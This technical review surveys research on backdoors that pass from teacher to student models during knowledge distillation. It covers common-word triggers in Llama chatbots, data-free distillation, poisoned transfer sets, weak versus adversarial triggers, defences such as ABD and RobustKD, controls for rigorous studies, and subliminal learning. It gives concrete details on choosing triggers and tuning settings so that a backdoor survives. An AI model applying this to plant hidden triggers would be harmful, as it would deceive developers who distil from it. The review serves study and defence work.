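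Their trigger for Alpaca consists of the words "following", "given" and "sentence". They appear 4,585, 5,425 and 3,792 times in Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, but all three appear together only 128 times.

The toy model from the previous section shows how a student can learn such a trigger from its separate words. Suppose a chatbot computes one logit for complying with a request, while refusing has a logit of 0. The number x is +1 for a harmless request and −1 for a harmful one. The numbers t₁, t₂ and t₃ are each 1 if the corresponding trigger word is present and 0 if it is not. The backdoored teacher computes

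v = 6x + 2.5t₁ + 2.5t₂ + 2.5t₃

| Request | Teacher's logit | Probability of complying | In the transfer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no trigger words | 6 | 99.75% | Yes |
| Harmless, one trigger word | 8.5 | 99.98% | Yes |
| Harmful, no trigger words | −6 | 0.2% | No |
| Harmful, one trigger word | −3.5 | 2.9% | No |
| Harmful, all three trigger words | 1.5 | 81.8% | No |

The student has the same form, with its own weights:

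z = wx + u₁t₁ + u₂t₂ + u₃t₃

It starts with every weight at zero and trains to minimise ½(z − v)². The gradient for each trigger weight is

∂L/∂uₖ = (z − v)tₖ

With a single rare trigger, t was 0 in every example, so the weight never changed, but here each tₖ is 1 in thousands of examples. The student learns that w is 6 from harmless requests without trigger words. A harmless request containing "given" has a target of 8.5, which the student can match only if the weight for "given" is 2.5. It learns the other two weights in the same way.

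The student now has all the teacher's weights. Its logit for a harmful request with all three trigger words is −6 + 7.5 = 1.5, so it usually complies. Yet the transfer set contained no harmful requests and no example with more than one trigger word. A user who read the teacher's replies would have seen nothing unusual, because the teacher complies with harmless requests whether or not they contain a trigger word. The only trace of the backdoor is that a trigger word raises the probability of complying from 99.75% to 99.98%.

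If one of the trigger words is missing from the transfer set, the model predicts that the student's weight for that word stays at zero and its logit for the full trigger is −6 + 5 = −1. The student then complies 27% of the time instead of 82%, which means the backdoor is weaker but still present.

A real network could respond to the combination of words without responding to any word alone. The teacher would then compute something like

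v = 6x + 7.5t₁t₂t₃

This teacher behaves identically when all three words are present and when none are. But the product is zero whenever a word is missing, so a transfer set without the full trigger contains no trace of the backdoor. T-MTB can transfer through single words only to the extent that the teacher responds slightly to each one.

De Muri and colleagues found evidence that their teacher passes on its backdoor through instructions containing trigger words. They removed all such instructions from the Alpaca dataset, then put them back in stages, distilling a new student at each stage. The more they put back, the more of the backdoor reached the student. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one of the three trigger words, which greatly outnumber those with two or three.

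Other results fit the toy model less well. It predicts that a trigger of one common word would transfer easily, though such a trigger would be hard to hide. In the experiments, single-word triggers transferred poorly. More common words generally made better triggers, but no rule for choosing trigger words worked best on every dataset.

### How much of the backdoor reached the students

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters as the teacher and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion as the student. De Muri and colleagues tested two planted behaviours, complying with harmful requests and replying in French. Replying in French is harmless, but it makes transfer easy to measure because students of a clean teacher almost never do it on these prompts.

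The table shows the results for four pairs of models when the attacker expected the user to distil on Alpaca and the user did so:

| Teacher and student | FTR, harmful requests | ASR, harmful requests | FTR, French | ASR, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
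| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

The Llama 2 student allows the closest comparison with the six older backdoors, because it is the same kind of model as the earlier students and was trained on the same transfer set. It complied with 25.3% of triggered requests, while none of the earlier students exceeded 5.7%. Its teacher had an ASR of 96.3%, much higher than most of the earlier teachers'. But the "SUDO" teacher had a similar ASR of 93.3% and its student had only 2.0%, so the choice of trigger seems to have made a difference.

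The Qwen and Mistral students show why the FTR matters. The Mistral student complied with about 21% of harmful requests both with and without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training but had not inherited a working backdoor. The Qwen student complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it, so the trigger added only 18 percentage points.

French replies transferred more cleanly in every pair. One reason may be that any instruction in the transfer set can be answered in French, so the teacher can raise the probability of French words whenever an instruction contains a trigger word. Few instructions in Alpaca would reveal a tendency to comply with harmful requests.

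De Muri and colleagues report an ASR of up to about 60% in students. For harmful requests in the Llama 3 pair, the highest ASR in their tables under the usual training settings is 59.9%, with an FTR of 6.4%. That student was trained on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the attacker had prepared triggers for three datasets. The tests inserted every word from all the prepared triggers into each request, so the trigger was longer than the three-word one above. Each additional word raises the logit in the toy model, which may explain part of the increase.

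The user's training settings also had a large effect. With the Llama 3 pair and Alpaca, one pass through the data gave an ASR of 12.8% for harmful requests, compared with 23.9% for the usual two. Raising the learning rate to two and a half times the usual rate increased the ASR to 59.6%, but the student's MMLU score fell from 0.60 to 0.51. At five times the usual rate, the ASR reached 78.9%, but the FTR rose to 18.0% and the MMLU score fell to 0.38. A user would probably notice losses of that size. With LoRA, which needs less computing power because it trains only a small set of added weights, one setting reached an ASR of 48.2% with an MMLU score of 0.58, so the ASR can be high without visible damage to the student.

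The teachers remained attractive to a user who checks only general ability. Adding the harmful-request backdoor to the Llama 3 teacher prepared for Alpaca lowered its MMLU score from 0.68 to 0.66. Its score changed most on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, falling from 0.55 to 0.46.

### Datasets the attacker did not anticipate

An attacker who guesses the wrong dataset may still succeed if the user's transfer set contains the same words. De Muri and colleagues distilled students of the Alpaca-based teacher on three other datasets. The table combines their results with the frequency of the trigger words, calculated by adding up their counts for the three words and dividing by the number of instructions:

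| Transfer set | Trigger words per 100 instructions | ASR, French | FTR, harmful requests | ASR, harmful requests | Clean teacher's student, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (anticipated) | 27 | 62.8% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 10% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 33 | 50.2% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 9% |
| ShareGPT (conversations) | 11 | 13.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 9% |
| OpenMathInstruct2 (mathematics) | 9 | 10.6% | 15.8% | 24.0% | 20% |

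The French results are clear evidence of transfer to unanticipated datasets, because the FTR was at most 3.5%. They also roughly follow how often the trigger words appear in each dataset. CodeAlpaca has more of these words than Alpaca, but "sentence" appears only 161 times in its 20,000 instructions, which resembles the case in the toy model where the student learns two of the three weights.

The results for harmful requests are much weaker. On ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca, the trigger raised the rate of harmful replies by about six percentage points, so some of the backdoor transferred. But even with the trigger, these students complied with no more harmful requests than a clean teacher's student did without it. On mathematics, distillation damaged the student's safety training even when the teacher was clean, and the trigger added little further harm.

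De Muri and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can often transfer even when the attacker has only partial information about the dataset. The results for French replies support this better than the results for harmful requests. Transfer also varied by trigger, and words chosen from the mathematics dataset, such as "integers" and "triangle", did not transfer French replies well to students trained on other subjects.

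An attacker can prepare for several datasets at once, but this can weaken the attack on one of them. When the attacker prepared for ShareGPT as well as Alpaca, the ASR for harmful requests rose from 7.8% to 37.7% in the ShareGPT student but fell from 23.9% to 13.8% in the Alpaca student. Adding CodeAlpaca raised the ASR in the CodeAlpaca student to 36.9%. The attacker therefore does not need to know the exact dataset, but a good list of candidates helps considerably.

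### Distillation without any data

Some users have a teacher but no suitable data, for example because privacy law protects the medical records or photographs the teacher was trained on. Data-free distillation uses synthetic or unrelated images instead. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong et al., 2023) tests whether this passes on backdoors not designed to survive distillation.

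Researchers made ten backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different trigger, and distilled students from them in four ways. When they distilled with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the backdoors mostly disappeared. Two data-free methods, ZSKT and CMI, generated synthetic images, and a third method cut its images from a single large picture. With each of these three, between three and eight of the ten backdoors passed to the student with an attack success rate above 90%.

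The way the software generates images explains much of this. Images on which the teacher and student already agree teach the student nothing, so ZSKT searches for images x on which they disagree most:

maximise KL(T(x)‖S(x))

T(x) and S(x) are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. In the single-trigger toy model, the teacher's logit is 2x + 10t and the student's is wx + ut, so their disagreement is

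v − z = (2 − w)x + (10 − u)t

Once the student has learned the ordinary task, w is 2 and the first term is zero. If u is still 0, only setting t to 1 produces any disagreement. The search can therefore rediscover the trigger even if nobody put it in the data, and the teacher then supplies the attacker's label for it.

This does not explain the images cut from a picture, because they were made without a search. Hong and colleagues attribute the transfer there to the teacher's soft targets, which can reflect the backdoor even on images without the trigger. One of the triggers, a watermark spread over the whole image, also looks somewhat like random noise, and they suggest that randomly altered images may resemble it by chance. Pang and colleagues suspected something similar about the unrelated photographs in their experiments.

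Some backdoors did not pass to the student even when distillation used synthetic images. With ZSKT, a striped pattern had an ASR of 0% in the student, and a faint pattern over the whole image had 0.3%. The teacher's size may matter too, since a small checkerboard trigger had an ASR of 96.9% in the student of a 16-layer teacher but only 4.6% in the student of a 40-layer one.

Hong and colleagues also developed a defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free Knowledge Distillation (ABD), which has two parts. The first looks for suspicious images. A backdoor usually depends on a few channels in the teacher's deeper layers, while the recognition of an ordinary object depends on many. If the software shuffles the channels, the teacher's answer for an ordinary image usually changes, but its answer for a triggered image often stays the same. Each image gets a score:

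s(x) = log KL(T̃(x)‖T(x))

T̃ is the shuffled teacher, and a low score marks an image as suspicious. In one test, a clean image scored higher than a triggered one 98.4% of the time. ABD then discourages the generator from making suspicious images or, if the images already exist, gives the suspicious ones less weight.

Near the end of training, the second part searches for one small change that alters the student's answers as much as possible when added to many different images. It then trains the student to ignore that change. This resembles adversarial training, but the search is for a single pattern that works on every image, as a trigger does.

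The table shows the results for ZSKT, with distillation on clean CIFAR-10 images for comparison. The averages cover all ten attacks:

| Backdoor | ASR, synthetic images | ASR, synthetic images with ABD | ASR, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (checkerboard) | 96.9% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Trojan (watermark) | 93.9% | 22.5% | 11.1% |
| Trojan (3 × 3 square) | 96.8% | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Blend | 74.4% | 23.1% | 4.3% |
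| Average ASR | 48.3% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Average accuracy | 78.3% | 72.3% | 75.5% |

ABD removed most of the transferred backdoors but lowered accuracy by about six points. An ASR of 33.3% would still be very useful to an attacker, and accuracy sometimes fell much further. For the watermark trigger and images cut from a picture, ABD lowered the ASR from 100% to 21.8% but also lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 62.3%. ABD's two parts, shuffling and retraining the student, work best together. Against the watermark backdoor, shuffling alone left an ASR of 57.0%, and retraining alone left 44.1%.

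Students distilled on clean images from the teacher's own task were safer and slightly more accurate than students distilled on synthetic images with ABD. A user who can obtain clean images from that task has little reason to use the data-free method.

### A defence based on feature variance

Feature distillation gives a backdoor another way into the student, because the student learns to match values in the teacher's middle layers as well as its outputs. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran 100 random CIFAR-100 images through a clean classifier and three backdoored ones. The variance of these middle-layer values, or how widely they spread around their average, was much larger in all three backdoored networks than in the clean one.

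Their defence, RobustKD, reduces this variance in the teacher's features before the student learns from them. This also removes useful information, so a second loss keeps the cleaned features accurate on the ordinary task. Training alternates between the two aims. Unlike Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a network of the same size, RobustKD produces a smaller student.

Chen and colleagues report that RobustKD reduced the ASR by 85% on average in tests with six networks and four datasets. They also found that it worked against attackers who knew about the defence. But the main experiments covered only two kinds of backdoor, and large feature variance is an observed pattern that other backdoors may not show. The broad comparison by Dunnett and colleagues in the previous section is a reason to wait for independent tests on other networks and attacks.

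### How realistic the threat is

The attacks differ in what the attacker must know. ADBA and ATBA assume the attacker knows the user's dataset, and ATBA also assumes the same kind of architecture. T-MTB needs only a reasonable guess at the dataset or its vocabulary. The backdoors in Hong and colleagues' experiments required no knowledge of the user's data, but they depended on the user having no clean data to distil on.

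An attacker can often make a reasonable guess at the transfer set for a chatbot, because developers reuse a few well-known instruction datasets. If the teacher specialises in a field such as programming, the attacker can focus on datasets from that field. Guessing is much harder if the user has a private transfer set. For classifiers, Wang and Zhao call the transfer of backdoors "fundamentally delicate" when the attacker knows neither the dataset nor the training settings. Their view carries some weight because they built such an attack themselves.

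The user also has to choose the attacker's teacher. Chen and colleagues showed that this is technically easy by uploading a backdoored image classifier to Hugging Face, downloading it from another account and distilling it. The student still had the backdoor. But the same team acted as both attacker and victim, so the test shows only that the platform did not stop them.

It is much less clear how often developers distil from teachers they have no reason to trust. De Muri and colleagues argue that distillation is now common and that anyone can publish a model, but they give no figures for how many people use a stranger's model as a teacher. The best-known distilled models don't illustrate the threat well, because DeepSeek and Alibaba used their own teachers. A small developer who wants a Llama teacher can download it directly from Meta.

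The threat is more plausible when a stranger's model offers something the original lacks, such as better performance in medicine or a less common language. Developers publish many such models, and a user may have no equivalent from a known company. The user may also have little data in the field and use whatever dataset the model's publisher recommends, so an attacker who published the model would not have to guess which dataset the user will choose.

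## Whether the teacher, the data or the trigger is responsible

A student that misbehaves when the trigger is present may have inherited a backdoor from its teacher. It may instead have learned the behaviour from a poisoned transfer set, even if the teacher is clean. Or the trigger may be an adversarial pattern that fools any model, including one that nobody has tampered with. The attack success rate (ASR) can be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Replacing the teacher does not help if the transfer set is poisoned, and neither a new teacher nor new data helps if the trigger is an adversarial pattern.

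### A clean teacher and a poisoned transfer set

When an attacker adds falsely labelled pictures containing a trigger to a transfer set, a clean teacher's soft targets contradict the false labels, because the teacher doesn't respond to the trigger. *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025; later revised as *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*) measured how much this protects the student. Ordinary poisoning had an attack success rate close to 100% on CIFAR-10 and above 80% on CIFAR-100 when the student learned only from the labels, but close to zero on both when it learned only from the clean teacher's soft targets.

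Their own attack gets around this by adversarially altering pictures until the clean teacher gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and adding a small patch as the trigger. The teacher then supplies the false soft targets itself. Because all of these pictures contain the patch, the student learns to associate it with the wrong answer.

The toy model of stop signs and Post-its shows how a student can acquire a backdoor that its teacher lacks. A clean teacher ignores the Post-it, but it has a weakness that an adversarial alteration can exploit. Let a be 1 if a picture has been altered in this way and 0 if it has not:

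v = 2x + 6a

A clear stop sign has x = −1, so with the alteration its logit is −2 + 6 = 4 and the teacher answers "speed limit". The attacker adds a Post-it to every altered sign and puts the pictures in the transfer set. The student computes

z = wx + ca + ut

where t is 1 if there is a Post-it. It learns from ordinary signs that w is 2. On the altered signs a and t are both 1, so c and u have the same gradient, and if they start at zero they stay equal. The student matches the teacher when c + u = 6, which makes both weights 3. An unaltered stop sign with a Post-it now has a logit of −2 + 3 = 1 in the student, which answers "speed limit". The teacher's logit is −2, so it still answers "stop".

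If the student finds the alteration easier to detect than the Post-it, c grows faster than u. The backdoor fails if u ends up below 2. This may explain why the choice of alteration mattered so much in the experiments. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 for test photographs that had the patch but no alteration:

| Alteration in the transfer set | ASR, labels and soft targets equally weighted | ASR, soft targets only |
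|---|---|---|
| None (clean transfer set) | 4% | 3% |
| Many small gradient steps (PGD) | 99% | 99% |
| One large gradient step (fast gradient sign method) | 68% | 24% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 13% | 6% |

In the control (top row), students of the same teacher, trained on clean data, almost never gave the attacker's answer when the patch was present. Since the patch does not produce that answer in clean models, and the teacher is clean, the poisoned data must be responsible for the 99%.

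The attack also worked when the attacker poisoned only some of the pictures in one class. Replacing 10% of the class gave an ASR of about 75%. In CIFAR-10 that is 500 pictures, or 1% of the training set. The ASR was at least 99% for every student size tested, from 11.2 million parameters down to 3 million.

Wu and colleagues' results on ten ImageNet classes are harder to interpret and are much weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 results. In one comparison, poisoned students classified at least 90% of triggered Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats. In another, the ASR was at most about 19% for photographs of Chihuahuas with only the trigger, and the researchers concluded that the patch alone generalised weakly. One type of student also had a high clean baseline, classifying up to 39% of triggered Chihuahuas as Egyptian cats without any poisoning.

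A transfer set can also create a trigger when the teacher has no backdoor. In an experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a language model wrote lists of numbers for different users. When the user was "Michael", the model had an instruction to answer in German. A student trained only on Michael's lists still answered in English. When the researchers added lists for other users, written without the instruction, the student answered in German if a prompt contained the name Michael and in English if it contained another name. The German came from the teacher, but the student linked it to the name only when the data included both kinds of list.

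### Triggers that fool clean models

An ordinary adversarial alteration is made for one particular image. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single alteration that makes a classifier get a large share of all images wrong. Write k(x) for the classifier's answer on image x. An alteration v is universal if, for an image chosen at random,

Pr[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the share of images on which it may fail and ε limits the size of the alteration. These alterations often work on networks with other architectures too. An attacker who has one does not need a backdoor, since it may fool the student whoever the teacher was.

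Researchers who design backdoors to survive distillation can unintentionally produce such a pattern. In ADBA, for example, the attacker adjusts the trigger until it pushes images towards the chosen class in both the teacher and a stand-in student. Wang and Zhao argue that this is close to the usual way of making a universal perturbation.

To test the idea, they measured what this report can call the target gain: the share of images that a model puts in the attacker's class with the trigger, minus the share without it. They call a trigger weak if its gain on a clean model is small, typically no more than 10 percentage points. They then compared ADBA with BackWeak, their own attack, which uses a weak trigger. ImageNet-50 is a set of 50 ImageNet classes, and all the students have the same small architecture:

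| Dataset and attack | ASR, clean student | ASR, backdoored teacher's student | Accuracy, clean student | Accuracy, backdoored teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ADBA | 95.6% | 91.6% | 90.3% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, BackWeak | 3.7% | 97.5% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| ImageNet-50, ADBA | 0.8% | 62.0% | 76.3% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet-50, BackWeak | 2.5% | 81.4% | 76.3% | 75.7% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger fooled the clean student slightly more often than the student of the backdoored teacher. The 91.6% is therefore no evidence that the backdoor passed from teacher to student.

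On ImageNet-50, ADBA's trigger did not work on clean models, which Wang and Zhao attribute to the larger images. But the student's target gain was only 17.8 points. With an ASR of 62.0%, this implies that the student put about 45% of images in the attacker's class even without the trigger, so much of the apparent success came from a badly damaged model that favoured that class.

Wang and Zhao also made ADBA's trigger progressively weaker on CIFAR-10. As the trigger's gain on a clean teacher fell from 85 points to zero, the student's ASR fell from 92% to 7%. They take this as proof that ADBA depends on an adversarial trigger. However, the result for the weakest trigger is less informative than it looks, because the attack had already failed before distillation, with an ASR of only 8% in the backdoored teacher.

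Their other target was SCAR, the attack in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, whose backdoor stays dormant in the teacher and becomes active in the student. Wang and Zhao suspected a simpler explanation. If a trigger fools ordinary models, an attacker can train the teacher to resist it, and a student that learns only the ordinary task will still be vulnerable. They built a simplified attack on this principle:

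| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Target gain, clean teacher | ASR, attacker's teacher | ASR, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 32.5% |
| 24 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2% |
| 32 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 87.1% |

The attack worked on students only when the trigger was already strong against a clean teacher. With BackWeak's weak trigger, the student's ASR was about 2%. This shows that masking an adversarial pattern can imitate a dormant backdoor. It is weaker evidence about SCAR itself, because the simplified version leaves out SCAR's stand-in student and its most computationally demanding training stage. However, the abstract of *Taught Well Learned Ill* mentions a "pre-optimized trigger injection function", and Wang and Zhao note that in SCAR's own tests the attack failed when a plain patch replaced the optimised trigger.

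Neither team seems to have published a reply. The ADBA result comes from Wang and Zhao's reconstruction, since the original code was not public. They also limited the trigger's strength more tightly than the original paper did. This should make the trigger less adversarial, so it probably does not explain the 95.6% on clean students, though it may have contributed to the loss of accuracy.

### A weak trigger that still transfers

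BackWeak starts with an ordinary, accurate teacher. The attacker finds a faint pattern, the trigger, that nudges images towards the target class without changing many of the teacher's answers, then fine-tunes the teacher on images with that trigger. The user distils the teacher on different images, without the trigger or false labels. Clean students rarely respond to the trigger, so the teacher is the only possible source of the backdoor.

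The pattern changes each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and the attacker doesn't need a stand-in student. The crucial choice is the learning rate for the fine-tuning:

| Learning rate | ASR, teacher | ASR, student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.001 | 100.0% | 33.5% |
| 0.0001 | 99.9% | 97.4% |

The backdoor works almost perfectly in all three teachers, so the teacher's ASR is almost no help in predicting what the student will inherit. Wang and Zhao think that at a high learning rate the teacher learns to respond to the trigger separately, and its outputs on clean images hardly change, while a low learning rate spreads the change through the features that the teacher uses for every image. This slightly biases its soft targets on clean images, and the student copies that bias.

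The effects of the user's settings support this explanation. When the soft targets had a weight of 10% in the student's loss, with the correct labels making up the rest, the ASR was 18.5%. At a weight of 50% it was 97.4%, and at 90% it was 99.5%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased the ASR from 21.1% to 97.4%, presumably because the bias lies in the teacher's smaller probabilities.

The opposite happened with ordinary data poisoning, where more weight on a clean teacher removed the backdoor. A developer could use this difference as a rough test by distilling again with another weight and checking whether the ASR rises or falls. The test would miss Wu and colleagues' altered pictures, which worked at every weight.

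The trigger does not have to be a calculated pattern. A plain white square, 5 pixels wide, had a gain of only 0.6 points on a clean teacher. After BackWeak fine-tuned the teacher, the same square had an ASR of 75% to 91% in students, depending on the form of distillation. This is strong evidence that a student can inherit a real backdoor from its teacher through clean data.

An adversarial trigger still helps. When Wang and Zhao relaxed their limits on ImageNet-50, the trigger's gain on a clean teacher rose from 6.7 to 21.3 points, and the ASR in one set of students rose from 42.8% to 88.8%. A trigger can therefore be partly adversarial and partly a backdoor, so its ASR on a clean model is more useful than calling it "weak" or "strong".

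BackWeak's main weakness is that the bias is easy to remove. After Neural Attention Distillation of the teacher, the student's attack success rate was 3.3%, about the same as a clean student's. The repair lowered the teacher's accuracy by 17 points and the student's by about four. A universal perturbation might well still work after the same treatment, because there is no planted behaviour to remove. To defend against one, a user would need something like adversarial training.

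### Selectivity and the student without a teacher

A language model's transfer set may contain the trigger, particularly if the prompts came from public sources. The student could then learn the backdoor from the teacher, the poisoned examples, or both. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained students with and without a teacher to see how much each source contributed.

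Their trigger was the rare string "tq", and the planted behaviour was to refuse an ordinary request with a fixed reply. In one version the string appeared between words at a random place in the instruction, and in the other it came at the end. Each teacher had 3 or 4 billion parameters. A smaller student from the same family trained on the teacher's replies and next-token probabilities for 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

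A high ASR would not show whether a model responds to "tq" or to any strange string. The researchers therefore also tested six control strings of the same length, such as "zx" and "qv", in the same position. They defined selectivity as

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅ + C₆) / 6

A is the rate of the planted refusal with the exact trigger, and each C is the rate with one control string. With a randomly placed trigger, the Qwen teachers refused 96% of requests containing "tq" and 51% of those containing a control string, so their selectivity was 45 points. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so their selectivity was −3 points. Distillation lowered selectivity by 48 points, and the students showed no sign of responding specifically to the trigger.

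These teachers also refused half of all requests with a meaningless pair of letters added, which the usual comparison with clean inputs would miss. They refused only 2% of requests with no added string, so the gap between the ASR and the false trigger rate (FTR) was 94 points, which would make them look much more precise than they were.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, control strings | Student, trigger | Student, control strings |
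|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, random | 96.3% | 51.4% | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.2, random | 99.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma 3, random | 99.9% | 14.1% | 79.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5, end | 99.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.2, end | 100.0% | 70.6% | 96.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 3, end | 99.7% | 13.1% | 97.4% | 16.9% |

Each figure is an average over three teachers or their students. With a randomly placed trigger, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, but for different reasons. In Qwen the backdoor failed to transfer, while in Gemma it transferred but became less precise. With the trigger at the end, all six Qwen and Llama students were more selective than their teachers. A Llama student that refuses 6% of the control strings cannot have learned that precision by copying a teacher that refuses 71% of them.

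To find the source, Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the 2,850 clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. Other students had a backdoored teacher but no triggered prompts. The table shows their selectivity in percentage points:

| Family and trigger position | Backdoored teacher, no triggered prompts | 150 triggered examples, no teacher | Both |
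|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, random | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.2, random | −0.1 | 3.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 3, random | 0.1 | 9.8 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5, end | 0.0 | 1.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2, end | 0.1 | 88.6 | 91.0 |
| Gemma 3, end | 0.0 | 77.1 | 80.5 |

When the trigger was at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned it from the 150 examples alone, refusing 87% to 93% of triggered requests. Adding a backdoored teacher raised their selectivity by only two or three points. The backdoors would have looked inherited if the experiment had not included students trained without a teacher.

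The teacher mattered more when the trigger's position varied, adding 16 points to the Llama students' selectivity and 44 to Gemma's. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger in a fixed place gives the student a consistent signal, while a trigger in 150 different contexts is hard to learn without help.

A backdoored teacher alone had almost no effect in any of the six cases. This agrees with what De Muri and colleagues found for rare triggers, but not with what they found for their own trigger made of common words. Removing the triggered prompts would therefore have protected every student in this experiment, but vetting the teacher would not have protected Llama or Gemma from an attacker who could write the replies as well as the prompts.

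The Qwen students needed both the teacher and the triggered prompts, but they may not have needed the teacher to have a backdoor. Students trained on the teacher's text without its probabilities refused 62% of requests with the trigger at the end, compared with about 10% without a teacher and 95% with full distillation. The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusals to the triggered prompts. Their training data differed only in the answers to the clean prompts, so the teacher's ordinary answers somehow helped the student learn the backdoor from the 150 triggered examples.

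Sumit and colleagues think the teacher's text is easier for the student to fit than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the poisoned examples. If so, answers from an untampered teacher might have worked just as well. Training a student on such answers plus the 150 refusals would test this, but the experiment did not include that combination.

Where the trigger worked in the instruction also depended on the data. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end still refused 44%, 84% and 89% of requests when the trigger was in the middle. Their distilled students refused 10% to 14% of these requests, but 85% to 88% when the trigger was at the end. Students trained without a teacher showed the same pattern. A tester who tried only the middle position would wrongly conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

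These results come from one trigger, a rare string, and one refusal used as the response, in students with at most about a billion parameters. A transfer set in which 5% of prompts contain the trigger is heavily poisoned. For Qwen, with the trigger at the end of the prompt, 60 triggered prompts were too few to transfer the backdoor and 150 were enough. The experiment does not show whether the number of triggered prompts or their share of the data matters, so a much larger transfer set with 150 triggered prompts might be just as dangerous.

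### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims a student inherited a backdoor needs several comparisons:

- The same trigger on a clean student, distilled in the same way from an untampered teacher. A high rate here points to an adversarial trigger.
- A student trained without the teacher, if the transfer set contains the trigger or anything else an attacker may have written.
- Inputs with similar but wrong triggers, as well as inputs with none.
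- The trigger in more than one position, with teacher and student tested on the same inputs.
- Several students of each teacher. Three Qwen students of one teacher had selectivities of 45, 66 and 42 points, although they differed only in which prompts had the trigger and in the order of training.

Changing one thing at a time also helps. Mansurov and colleagues, for example, used the same 3,000 prompts for sequence and logit distillation, so the prompts cannot explain the difference between the student models.

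Judged by this list, the claims for ADBA and SCAR are the weakest. Wang and Zhao say that the triggers in earlier attacks of this kind may not have been tested on clean models, and their own results suggest that doing so would have changed the conclusion. The same doubt applies to ATBA, the related attack on text classifiers.

In the on-policy attack by Fu and colleagues, the attacker may rely on a very small number of triggered prompts in the transfer set, so it is important to compare the result with a student trained without the backdoored teacher. But a triggered prompt with no planted answer gives the student less to learn from than Sumit and colleagues' 150 examples did.

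De Muri and colleagues' results for French replies are more convincing than their results for harmful requests, because the French results pass the comparison with a clean teacher's students. The transfer sets also contained no planted text.

Studies of defences also need the clean student as a baseline. One of Wang and Zhao's clean students, which had no backdoor, put 11.9% of triggered images in the attacker's class. After Neural Attention Distillation on a backdoored teacher of the same type, the student's rate was 9.8%. Without the baseline, that 9.8% would look like the remains of a backdoor.

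## What passes through text and what passes through probabilities

In the toy models so far, a backdoor reached the student only if the transfer set contained something connected to it, such as one word of the trigger. Even the student that recognised 3s without training on any had trained on other digits that share strokes with a 3. Subliminal learning seems to be an exception, because the student picks up a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to it. A person or filter checking that data finds nothing to remove.

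### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, the teacher has a system prompt (an instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's message) telling it that it loves owls. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

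1. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
2. A filter deletes every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The student, which starts as the same model as the teacher, trains on the remaining lists. It never sees the instruction about owls.
4. The tester asks the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student names the owl more often than before. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, got similar results with lists of colours, names and minerals, and with summaries of news stories. The strength of the effect varied a lot. Through the summaries, a preference for whales reached almost 100%, while a preference for giraffes did not pass.

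The effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The researchers also trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student that started as the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters after training on those answers, while an identical student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers scored 26.6%. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5% with the counting teacher and 9.3% with an ordinary one. Nemotron was able to learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

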